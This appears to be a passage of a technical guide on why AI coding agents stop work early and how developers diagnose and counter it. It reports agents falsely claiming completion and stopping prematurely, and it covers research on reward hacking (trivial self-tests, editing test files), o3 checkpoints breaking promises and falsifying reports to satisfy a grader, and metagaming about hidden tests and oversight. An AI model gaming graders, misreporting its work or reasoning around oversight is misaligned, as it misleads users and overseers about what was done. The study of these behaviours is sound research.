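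Some users still suspect that adaptive thinking is to blame. After people on Hacker News complained that the model rushed to finish even at high effort, Cherny read five transcripts that one of them had sent. Every request had used high effort, so the default effort setting was not the cause. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a fixed reasoning budget as a temporary workaround. One user reported that it made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts got similarly poor results with it. The post-mortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

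Comparing harnesses might have settled whether the model or Claude Code was at fault, and several people in the Hacker News thread described informal comparisons. One had used Claude models in a different harness, pi, since December and said they had become unusable there too, though the harness had hardly changed. That contradicts Anthropic's statement that the problems did not affect its API. Another user found that Opus 4.6 worked fine in the code editor Cursor with a 200,000-token window but noticeably worse with a million-token window. An outside tracker of Claude Code's performance showed no problem. None of these people ran the same tasks in both setups, so no report is stronger evidence than the others.

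The codebase may have changed as well. Laurenzo's team had merged 191,000 lines in one weekend during the good period, and one commenter suggested that the agents were now performing worse because of the messy code they had written. A fair test would restore the code from early February and run a task from that time with the current model, first with adaptive thinking on and then with it off. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

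At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through internal use or its evaluations. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The length limits passed several weeks of testing, and engineers saw their effect only when they removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A clean result on the checks above therefore means little unless the tester runs the same build and the same kind of session as the people who complained.

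### Context anxiety

In the Laurenzo data, the agent cited session length in only four of the categorised stops. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a much stronger tendency to cut work short because of length. Cognition described this behaviour after rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around the model in 2025. Sonnet 4.5 began summarising its progress and closing out tasks more quickly as it neared the end of its context window. It also took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it had plenty of room left but wrongly estimated that the window was nearly full. Cognition called this "context anxiety", though all the evidence for it is behavioural.

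The problem was apparently the model's estimate of its remaining context. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and would state a precise but wrong number. Cognition responded by enabling a test version with a million-token window. Anthropic's context training for Haiku 4.5 addresses the same weakness by changing the model rather than the window.

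However, a bigger window both raises the model's stated budget and lets more text accumulate in its context. Several Claude Code users in 2026 blamed the million-token window for worse work and went back to the smaller one. To test for context anxiety alone, a developer can state the larger budget but keep actual use within the old limit. If the agent then no longer wraps up early, its estimate of the remaining space was the cause.

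Anthropic tried two ways to stop agents from wrapping up early while building a harness for jobs lasting several hours. The first was compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and the same agent continues. This frees space in the context window, but the agent still carries on from a long history, and Sonnet 4.5 kept wrapping up early. The second was a context reset, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with only a structured handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps. Sonnet 4.5 worked well over long tasks only with resets.

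Resets complicate the harness and use extra tokens and time. The new agent also has only the information in the handoff, so if the old agent left out a requirement, the new one can complete everything it was given and still leave that part undone. Compaction has a similar weakness because nobody can be sure in advance which details later turns will need. Anthropic now keeps the complete log outside the context window, where the harness can look up old messages.

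When Anthropic ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone, though the more detailed account of the harness work says the model only "largely" removed it. The engineers called the resets "dead weight", dropped them and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Neither account gives a rate of early stops for either model, so the size of the change is unknown.

Still, the comparison is useful because the harness stayed the same and the model changed. It indicates that context anxiety was a tendency of Sonnet 4.5, triggered as the context window filled, and that the harness could work around it without having caused it. It also shows that a fix can become unnecessary when the model changes. A developer who kept the resets for Opus 4.5 would have added needless overhead to every run and might have credited the resets with the model's good behaviour.

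Anthropic looked for such leftovers much as in the checks above, by removing one component of the harness at a time. This worked better than a first attempt to cut the harness back radically, which lost performance and left the engineer unable to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed to divide the work into short stages, and the agent building a music program ran coherently for over two hours without them. A separate evaluator agent still caught missing features.

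### How much depends on the harness

After ruling out the obvious faults, it helps to know whether the model or the harness usually has more influence. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents, which combined 8 frameworks (the paper's term for harnesses) with 14 models. Every agent attempted the same 500 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, apart from a few missing runs.

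Mehtiyev and Assunção first measured agreement, the share of tasks that two agents either both solved or both failed. Agents using the same model in different frameworks agreed on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85–88% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5. Agents using different models in the same framework agreed on 47–85% of tasks in SWE-agent and 66–88% in OpenHands. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model is the main influence.

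The low end of those ranges exaggerates the contrast. Two of the models in SWE-agent solved 15.1% and 66.6% of the tasks, so they could have agreed on at most 48.5%, whatever the harness. Models of similar strength make a fairer comparison, and the top of the OpenHands range, 88%, is as high as the agreement for Claude 4 Sonnet across frameworks. The 93% for Opus 4.5 is more convincing because its two agents each solved about 79% of the tasks and would have agreed on roughly 67% by chance.

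Mehtiyev and Assunção also report that the gap between frameworks shrank as models improved, from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Opus 4.5. The first two figures compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, but the third compares OpenHands with Sonar. With Claude 4 Sonnet, EPAM's framework solved 76.8%, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent, so the choice of framework evidently still mattered a good deal for that model.

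OpenHands gives the model 5,602 characters of instructions and SWE-agent gives it about 350, yet agents in the two frameworks did nearly the same amount of checking, with 20.0 and 18.2 actions per run. The prompts did change which tools the agents used. This is weak evidence that adding a paragraph on thoroughness to the system prompt won't do much to prevent early stopping.

The study did not label premature stops, but two of its findings are relevant to them. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful agents took 44.0 steps on average and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. Early stopping would produce such a gap, but weaker models may take fewer steps for other reasons. Agents that waited longer before their first edit also solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents.

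These habits hardly varied with the size of the repair. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large fixes, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet took nine or ten steps before its first edit on either. If the same is true outside short Python repairs, a sudden drop in how much an agent reads, like the one in Laurenzo's logs, is more likely to come from a changed model or setting than from harder tasks.

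The study is a limited guide to diagnosis because it is observational, with one run per agent and task. Its agents also came from a public leaderboard, and developers have good reason to fix a harness before they submit it. A fault like Claude Code's deletion bug, which appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, would probably never appear in leaderboard runs. The results therefore make the model the more likely cause of an early stop only if the harness has already passed the six checks.

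## Checking what training taught the model to count as finished

If an agent still stops early when its harness works properly and it has plenty of context left, the next thing to examine is its training. Most developers can't examine it directly, because they use the model through an API and its maker says little about the rewards it used. But they can work out how each possible training fault would show up in the agent's trajectories, and look for those signs.

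### Four hypotheses and their traces

1. Narrow tests. The graders in RL checked only part of each task, so work beyond that part earned nothing. The agent should finish the parts that tests usually cover and neglect the rest, such as edge cases, error handling and documentation. It should do this whatever it believes about how anyone will check its work this time.

2. Cost penalties. Training subtracted reward for each step, token or second, which made stopping pay. The agent should avoid slow jobs such as full builds, and put in much the same effort on easy and hard tasks.

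3. Conversational training. The model learned from chats, in which a good reply often ends by handing control back to a person. Its early stops should come at natural boundaries and contain a question or an honest list of what remains. They should become rarer when the prompt says that nobody will answer. Fine-tuning on short example runs could leave a similar trace.

4. Grader guessing. The model forms a belief about what its grader will check and does that much. Its reasoning may mention tests or graders. The amount of work should change when the belief changes, even if the task stays the same.

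More than one of these hypotheses can be true of the same model, and no single one fits all the runs described so far. In Multi-step SWE, agents ended 26% of failed requests with a list of known gaps. That looks like the result of conversational training, since an agent trying to pass a shallow check has little reason to report what is missing. The 52% that ended with an unqualified claim of completion fit narrow tests or grader guessing better, though some of those agents may simply have missed the fault.

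Cost penalties could explain why agents left so much time unused on failed requests in that benchmark. They are a poor explanation for behavior on Cim and colleagues' shorter tasks, where agents typically took 35–60% of their steps after the fix was in place. A model that had learned to save steps would be unlikely to do that.

### When stopping earns more reward

A small sum shows how the first two faults would work. Suppose an agent has spent 40 steps on the main part of a task. It can stop there, or spend another 60 steps on edge cases and the remaining requirements. The reward is 1 if the grader's tests pass and 0 if they fail, minus a cost c for every step:

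expected reward = P(tests pass) − c × steps

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a narrow grader tests only the main part of the work, which passes with probability 0.90 at both step 40 and step 100. A broad grader tests everything, and the work passes with probability 0.30 at step 40 and 0.75 at step 100.

| Grader | Cost per step | Stop at step 40 | Continue to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
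| Narrow | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Narrow | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Broad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Broad | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Broad | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

With the narrow grader and no step penalty, stopping and continuing earn the same reward, so training favors neither. Any small disadvantage to continuing, such as a tiny step penalty, a discount that makes later rewards worth less, or a slight risk that further edits break working code, then favors stopping. If further edits broke working code in 3% of runs, continuing would earn about 0.87 instead of 0.90.

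With the broad grader, the extra 60 steps raise the chance of passing by 0.45, so continuing increases the expected reward as long as the penalty per step is below 0.0075. Above that, the agent does better by stopping early, even though the grader tests everything. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, both choices have a negative expected reward, and the best policy is to give up immediately.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a coding agent with a reward that had both faults. The agent, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then the code. A second language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent also earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. This reward counted ten times as much as the one for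 the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agent was writing trivial tests, like the empty-list test in Fu's example. In one transcript, where the problem was to sort a list of numbers, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it repeated a single test and returned a constant.

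The reward explains each of these choices. Ten copies of a correct test received full marks for quality. Harder tests would not have raised that score, and each one that the code failed would have lowered the code reward by a tenth. The length penalty also favoured `return A`, which is eight characters shorter than `return sorted(A)` and so scores 0.016 higher. This difference is small, but both versions pass all ten tests, so nothing offsets it. Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty probably strengthened the behaviour.

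They also trained an agent on the same rewards but optimised each step only for its own reward, so that easy tests could no longer benefit it later. That agent wrote `sorted(A)`. It earned less reward in training but did better on held-out tests.

This is good evidence that RL can teach an agent to set itself an easy standard. It is weaker evidence about early stopping, because every episode had exactly two steps and the agent could not choose when to finish. The agent's own tests also determined its score. In the behaviour Fu describes, the evaluation has separate tests, so an easy self-test doesn't improve the agent's score unless those tests are easy too. The agent also started with a prompt telling it to be a bad programmer, so that RL would have something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues believe this subtly affected what it learned.

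Another experiment in the paper shows that a penalty on length does not always shorten a run. An agent on a small grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The reward for a second box equalled the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasted at most 50, so the penalty was far too small to make the agent stop. Before blaming a company's length penalty for early stopping, one therefore has to know how large it is relative to the reward for finishing.

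### How the reward-seeking study changes a model's beliefs

Fu favours the grader-guessing explanation, calling it reward seeking, and it has the most direct research behind it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the main experiment in July 2026.

A model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what the user asked whenever the grader rewards what the user asked for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They used fine-tuning rather than a prompt because a model may disbelieve an odd claim about its grader or take it for a test. In one of their trials, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

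The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a coding habit with two exclusive options, neither of them better. One example is building a Python list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
2. Have a language model write documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about an invented world. In it, OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions, while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants loops. Each party's preference gets about 4,600 documents. They describe what the parties want and never show a model acting on it.
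3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the result as the grader gap:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

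Here f is the habit (comprehensions), ¬f is its opposite (loops), G is the grader and D is the other party. The first term is how often the model uses comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them and the other party doesn't. The second is how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

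The documents include a second party because, in early trials where they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that wrote more comprehensions might then have done so because it inferred that the user preferred them. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences removes that explanation.

### What the study found

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from the capability-focused RL training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They tested three coding habits and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and every other party widened in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later model had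 not just become more responsive to documents in general.

The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and mixed on an agentic coding evaluation built from 133 practice exercises. The agentic evaluation is much closer to what coding agents do, so the average probably makes the trend look better established for them than it is.

Another experiment tested a choice between honesty and finishing the task instead of coding style. The model needed an editing tool to complete a coding job, but to get access, it had to promise its supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

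| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the later model's rate before the fine-tuning, which suggests that the later model may already have treated finishing as what counted. The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation, where the model could avoid a penalty only by falsifying regulatory reports.

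The last comparison used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained with RL until they cheated by editing the test files. For one, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on the comprehension habit in short Python problems was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. These figures measure how much coding style changed between the two beliefs, not how often the model cheated. In the other, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already judged that Kimi absorbed the cheating less strongly, and the measurement is consistent with that independent impression.

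### Objections to the study

Højmark and colleagues raise most of the serious objections themselves. The rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short and simple. In more complex tasks the models often failed to recall the planted beliefs, so a small gap there may reflect failed recall rather than a lack of sensitivity to the grader. That could explain the weaker agentic result, but it also means the method is least reliable on the long tasks where early stopping matters most.

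Fine-tuning on thousands of invented documents may also change a model in other ways, and the researchers did not compare the original and altered models broadly on unrelated prompts. Both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking well below its starting point, which hints at a side effect, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty at length. Side effects shared by the two altered copies would largely cancel out when measuring the gap between them, but any that differed could still affect it.

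These checkpoints had also not been through the safety training meant to make a model follow its developer, so they may side with the grader more than a released model would. However, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and it already leaned towards the grader. The preferences that the documents attributed to OpenAI's leadership were also strange for executives, such as a strict policy on quotation marks. A model might reasonably give them little weight, which would inflate the gap at every checkpoint but would not by itself explain why the gap grew.

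The experiment records behaviour without looking inside the model, so its results don't establish that the model has anything like a goal of pleasing the grader. RL on coding tasks may instead have strengthened a general association between code and tests. This distinction isn't very important for diagnosing early stops, because under either explanation the agent's behaviour should change with its beliefs about the check.

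### Metagaming

Grader guessing also requires the model to reason about a grader that nobody has mentioned. In March 2026, OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* reported that models increasingly did this over the same o3 training run. The post uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. In one coding task, the model considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch how it had bypassed the requirements.

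That task was impossible by design, and the evaluation checked whether the model would falsely claim to have completed it. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of runs late in capability training and in 58.3% of runs with the released o3. In the evaluation on falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the model almost stopped falsifying logs. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model's reasons changed in that evaluation or it only stopped writing them down.

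Fu relies on a different figure from the same post. During the capability training, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%. This rise occurred only in alignment evaluations, and Fu notes that the share stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks. Metagaming more broadly did increase on the engineering tasks, which is enough for Fu's argument, since an agent can wonder about hidden tests without deciding that it is in an evaluation.

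We know less about how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal Codex traffic. On the hard tasks in Multi-step SWE, agents falsely claimed completion on about a third of all requests. The two figures come from different models and settings, but if grader guessing causes a large share of early stops, models must do most of that guessing without writing it down.

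Some evidence suggests that it can. On evaluations designed to tempt the o3 checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

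A thought that appears in the written reasoning is also weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of bad behaviour ended up about where it had started. If an agent mentions hidden tests just before stopping early, that is worth noting, but it might have stopped at the same point without the thought.

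### The step from reward seeking to early stopping

None of these experiments measured when an agent stops. Farquhar and colleagues fixed the number of steps. Højmark and colleagues counted coding habits, broken promises and falsified reports, and OpenAI counted reasoning about oversight and the misbehaviour that sometimes went with it. The link between reward seeking and early stopping is therefore Fu's inference, and no experiment published since July appears to have tested it.

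The inference also requires that the agent expects a shallow check, because reward seeking alone doesn't favour stopping. In the promise-breaking task, the honest course was to stop and report that the job couldn't be done, but the later checkpoint usually kept working when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. A reward-seeking agent that expected a thorough hidden test suite might work longer than one that disregards graders.

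An agent that guesses a grader exists can also take a different shortcut. Fu describes a case from the software company Cursor in which an agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because its copy of the software already contained the fix. The agent concluded that the task was probably an evaluation and then looked for the published fix instead of working one out.

According to Højmark and colleagues, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. The model-written review in Anthropic's system card described internal discussions that mentioned the finished model stopping early and presenting this as principled. These reports from model developers suggest a possible link, but neither shows that the guessing during training caused the later stops.

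Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also tried suppressing grader awareness directly, by damping the internal signals associated with the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic described the effects as mainly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. That is slight evidence against the idea that the model's guesses about the grader control something as basic as how much work it does. A stronger test would use the same technique on long tasks and record whether the agent worked longer and finished more.

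The method of contrasting beliefs could also test the inference. One copy of a model would learn that graders run a quick check while users inspect everything, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would attempt the same long tasks, and the resume test would show how many of their stops were premature. If models stop early because they guess what the grader will check, the copy that expects graders to check quickly should stop early more often, and the difference should be larger in later checkpoints. If a narrow reward or a cost penalty has given the model a fixed habit, the two copies should stop at about the same point.

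Developers who can't fine-tune the model can try a weaker version of this test with prompts. They would run each task under four conditions, telling the agent that either an automated grader or the user will check the result, and that the check will be either quick or thorough. Any cooperative agent might do more when it expects a thorough check, so that difference alone proves little. Under grader guessing, the difference should be larger when the grader does the checking. However, a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect a trap and deliberately favour the user, which is why Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning. Finding a larger difference for the grader would therefore be more informative than not finding one.

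## Making the agent continue after it tries to stop

A developer can make an agent continue without knowing why it stopped. The simplest methods give the agent more time or turns without judging its work. The mildest is an instruction to persist, and a somewhat stronger one is a fixed "continue" message sent each time the agent tries to stop. Two even stronger methods are a harness with no stop action, where the agent works until time runs out, and a loop that keeps restarting the agent on the same goal with an empty context window.

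### Instructions to persist and longer deadlines

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* includes a well-known persistence instruction. It tells the model that it is in a multi-turn exchange, so that it doesn't hand control back to the user too early. OpenAI recommends it as one of three reminders for every agent prompt, so a gain from adding all three would not show how much the persistence instruction contributed. GPT-4.1's 55% score on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's harness doesn't isolate the instruction's effect either, because it also reflects the model's training and the rest of the harness. OpenAI later put persistence first in its advice to developers moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

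The reminder best suits an agent that stops to ask whether it should continue, as GPT-5 often did on NL2Repo-Bench. Adding it takes almost no effort, so it is sensible to try it first.

Stating a longer deadline is almost as easy, and the evidence for it is much better. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so the agent must decide when its work is good enough. Across a wide range of limits, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after using 60–75% of the time allowed. Cole and colleagues then changed only the limit and told Opus the new figure.

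| Task | Stated limit | Typical time worked | Gain in score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | 4 → 8 hours | 1.1 → 2.5 hours | 14.3 points (8.2 to 20.7) |
| Aircraft design | 8 → 16 hours | 2.5 → 8.9 hours | 10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3) |
| Storm-surge forecast | 4 → 8 hours | 2.3 → 3.4 hours | 7.1 points (3.6 to 10.5) |

Opus planned less work when its time limit was shorter. It was never cut off, because no run in these comparisons reached its limit. On most of the tasks where Cole and colleagues read its trajectories, Opus looked up its deadline in the first step or two and stopped when it estimated that too little time remained for another change and a full check. In aircraft design, it had twelve test flights and usually submitted soon after the last one. With a longer limit, it spaced the flights further apart and did more between them.

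GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft whether its limit was 8 hours or 16, and scored the same. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol already use nearly all of any limit. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small open models told they had twice the budget made roughly twice as many calls to a failing information source and succeeded no more often. A longer deadline therefore suits a model that adjusts its pace to the limit and can use the extra time productively. The harness also has to allow the full time stated, or it will cut off an agent that planned around the deadline.

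A harness can also repeat the information during the run. One intervention in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) is a short message about elapsed time, sent at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit.

### A "continue" message at every stop

Fu's "crude forced loop" is the next step up. When the agent replies without a tool call, the harness sends a fixed message and carries on. The goal feature in Codex, which Willison (2026) describes, also injects a continuation prompt at the end of a turn. A basic version needs only a few lines:

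```
steps, stalls = 0, 0
last = fingerprint(files)

while steps < MAX_STEPS:
    reply = model(history)
    steps += 1
    history.add(reply)
    if reply.has_tool_call:
        history.add(run(reply.tool_call))
        continue
    # The model has tried to stop.
    now = fingerprint(files)
    if now == last:
        stalls += 1
    else:
        stalls = 0
    last = now
    if stalls == MAX_STALLS:
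        return "no progress"
    history.add(CONTINUE_MESSAGE)

return "step cap reached"
```

The fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the files change. With MAX_STALLS set to 2, the run ends once the agent has tried to stop twice in a row without changing any files since its previous attempt. The same rule ends the run when the agent has really finished, after a few extra turns. A changed file is only a rough sign of progress, since an agent can keep rewording comments. A harness with access to tests should compare their results too.

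Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, measured the effect of such a message over very long runs. They gave two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns on each task of a security benchmark. Under the usual stopping rule, the agent chose to stop before the turn limit in more than 92% of each model's runs. In separate runs, the harness answered every attempt to stop with the same request for more work, and compacted the history when the context window was nearly full. The average score, out of 16, rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo.

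Most of the benefit came early. DeepSeek gained 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Between those two periods, the share of its turns that were attempts to stop rose from 1.0% to 41.9%. Kang and colleagues also found that once four of the last 20 replies had been attempts to stop, the agent gained nothing more before the next summary or the end of the run in 96.1% of cases for DeepSeek and 99.6% for MiMo. A cluster of attempts to stop is therefore a good signal to end the run for lack of progress, or to change the approach.

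Kang and colleagues tried the change of approach. At each cluster, their harness summarised the history and restarted the agent from the summary. They also instructed the model to record any claim that something was impossible as unproven, because DeepSeek had tended to stop sooner after summaries that contained such claims. With normal stopping, MiMo reached 32.4% of the benchmark's milestones in at least one of three runs. This coverage rose to 53.3% with the plain "continue" message and 67.0% with the new method.

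Coding agents probably gain less than these figures suggest. Kang and colleagues' agents could submit work to the real grader as often as they liked, and they kept credit for every milestone even if later work undid it. A coding agent usually sees only its own tests, and Cim and colleagues found that a late edit can ruin a correct patch. A "continue" message is most useful when the agent stops between stages with obvious work left, such as in the four-turn research run that ended before any code existed.

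### Budget forcing

A similar method works within a single response. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a special marker separates the two. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then controlled how long it reasoned with a method they called budget forcing. They inserted the marker to end the reasoning early. To extend it, they suppressed the marker when the model was about to produce it and appended the word "Wait", after which the model continued reasoning.

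Lengthening the reasoning raised the model's accuracy on AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or about two more correct answers.

Adding more "Waits" does not keep raising the score. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) reports that s1 improved with the fourth "Wait" and got worse with the fifth. It attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning to the method's practice of cutting reasoning short, which lowers scores at short reasoning lengths. *Budget Internalization* (2026) covers models trained by RL to answer within a fixed number of tokens. Appending "Wait" made such a model generate more tokens but did not restore its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. If cost penalties affect coding agents similarly, some agents may have lost part of their ability to use extra time, and forcing them to continue would only make them slower.

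Results from budget forcing apply only partly to agents, because adding "Wait" gives the model no new information, whereas an agent that continues can run a test and read the error. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, so it mainly suits developers who run open models themselves.

### PaperBench and the agent that could not stop

Removing the stop action forces the agent to use all its time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this, run at OpenAI. Each agent had to replicate one of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. It had to submit a repository with a script that would reproduce the paper's results on a fresh machine. A language model then graded the submission against a detailed list of requirements that the agent never saw, with 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. The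 score is the weighted share of requirements met.

The standard harness, BasicAgent, was an ordinary loop with a command line, Python, a web browser and a file reader. Agents had 12 hours and one GPU. Preliminary runs had often ended very quickly, so Starace and colleagues changed the "submit" tool to an "end task" tool that the agent was to use only when it was completely finished. In the system prompt, they instructed the agent to keep working until the time limit and not to stop before it had replicated every result.

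All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently finished early, claiming either that they were done or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. They usually justified stopping by saying they had been told to make only a partial replication. They hadn't been, but the task instructions did say that there might not be time for everything and that the agent shouldn't worry about parts it failed to reproduce. So even a blunt persistence prompt can fail, perhaps more easily when another instruction seems to permit doing less.

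Starace and colleagues then built IterativeAgent, which had no tool for ending the task. At every turn, the harness prompted the model to take only the next step. If the model replied without a tool call, the harness sent a message saying that plenty of time remained and that the model should carry on.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
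| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

o1's average score rose on all 20 papers, though on one only from 14.1% to 14.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell on 14 of the papers. Claude had not often finished early, so it had less to gain from losing the stop action, and the other changes could still lower its scores.

Because of those other changes, neither o1's gain nor Claude's loss can be attributed to forced continuation alone. The new system prompt asked for one step at a time, and it omitted the demand to replicate the whole paper and the reminder to check that the script reproduced its results. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had kept BasicAgent and removed only its ability to stop, but they do not report such a run.

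The type of requirement o1 met is also revealing.

| Requirement | BasicAgent, 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code contains a correct implementation | 19.5% | 43.3% | 42.4% |
| The experiment runs | 5.7% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| The results match the paper | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

At 12 hours, the whole gain came from writing more code. The agent was no better at getting that code to run, which was the purpose of the task. The missing reminder to check the script may partly explain this.

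Tripling the time from 12 to 36 hours raised o1's overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On the papers that Starace and colleagues also gave to human researchers, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. A 12-hour run cost about $400 per paper, so most of that spending improved the score little.

Later models don't stop nearly as early, but they too gain little from time added at the end. Cole and colleagues took finished runs on two OWE-Bench tasks, building design and page layout, and gave the agents another hour in a new run. Scores rose by half a point on average, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 2.0. Announcing a longer limit at the start produced large gains, although on different tasks. An agent that knows about the extra time in advance can plan a more ambitious design instead of mostly adjusting a finished one.

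Removing the stop action makes most sense for open-ended work, where a better result is always possible and the harness can keep the best version. When a task has a definite end, such as a bug fix, forcing the agent to continue after it has finished correctly can only waste money or damage its work.

### The Ralph Wiggum loop

In mid-2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley began running coding agents in an endless loop, which he named after Ralph Wiggum, a cheerful and hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. The technique went viral at the end of that year. In its simplest form it is one line for the command shell, with "agent" standing for whichever coding agent the developer uses:

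```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | agent; done
```

Each time the agent stops, the loop restarts it with the same prompt and an empty conversation. The agent continues from the code and notes that earlier passes left on disk. In the pseudocode above, a restart would replace the "continue" message with `history = [PROMPT]`. In an interview for Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley discusses avoiding compaction and managing "context rot", the decline in the quality of a model's work as its context window fills.

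The original technique was less automatic than the single line suggests. According to *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026), a set of notes on Huntley's own account, a person watches how the agent fails and refines the prompt between passes, so that person deserves some of the credit for any success. Huntley called the technique "deterministically bad in an undeterministic world", meaning that its failures are regular enough to learn from. Anthropic's version, which Feedbagel's *The Ralph Wiggum Technique* distinguishes from the original, uses a stop hook, the kind of script that Vanik used. A stop hook acts inside the running session, so it is closer to a "continue" message than to a restart.

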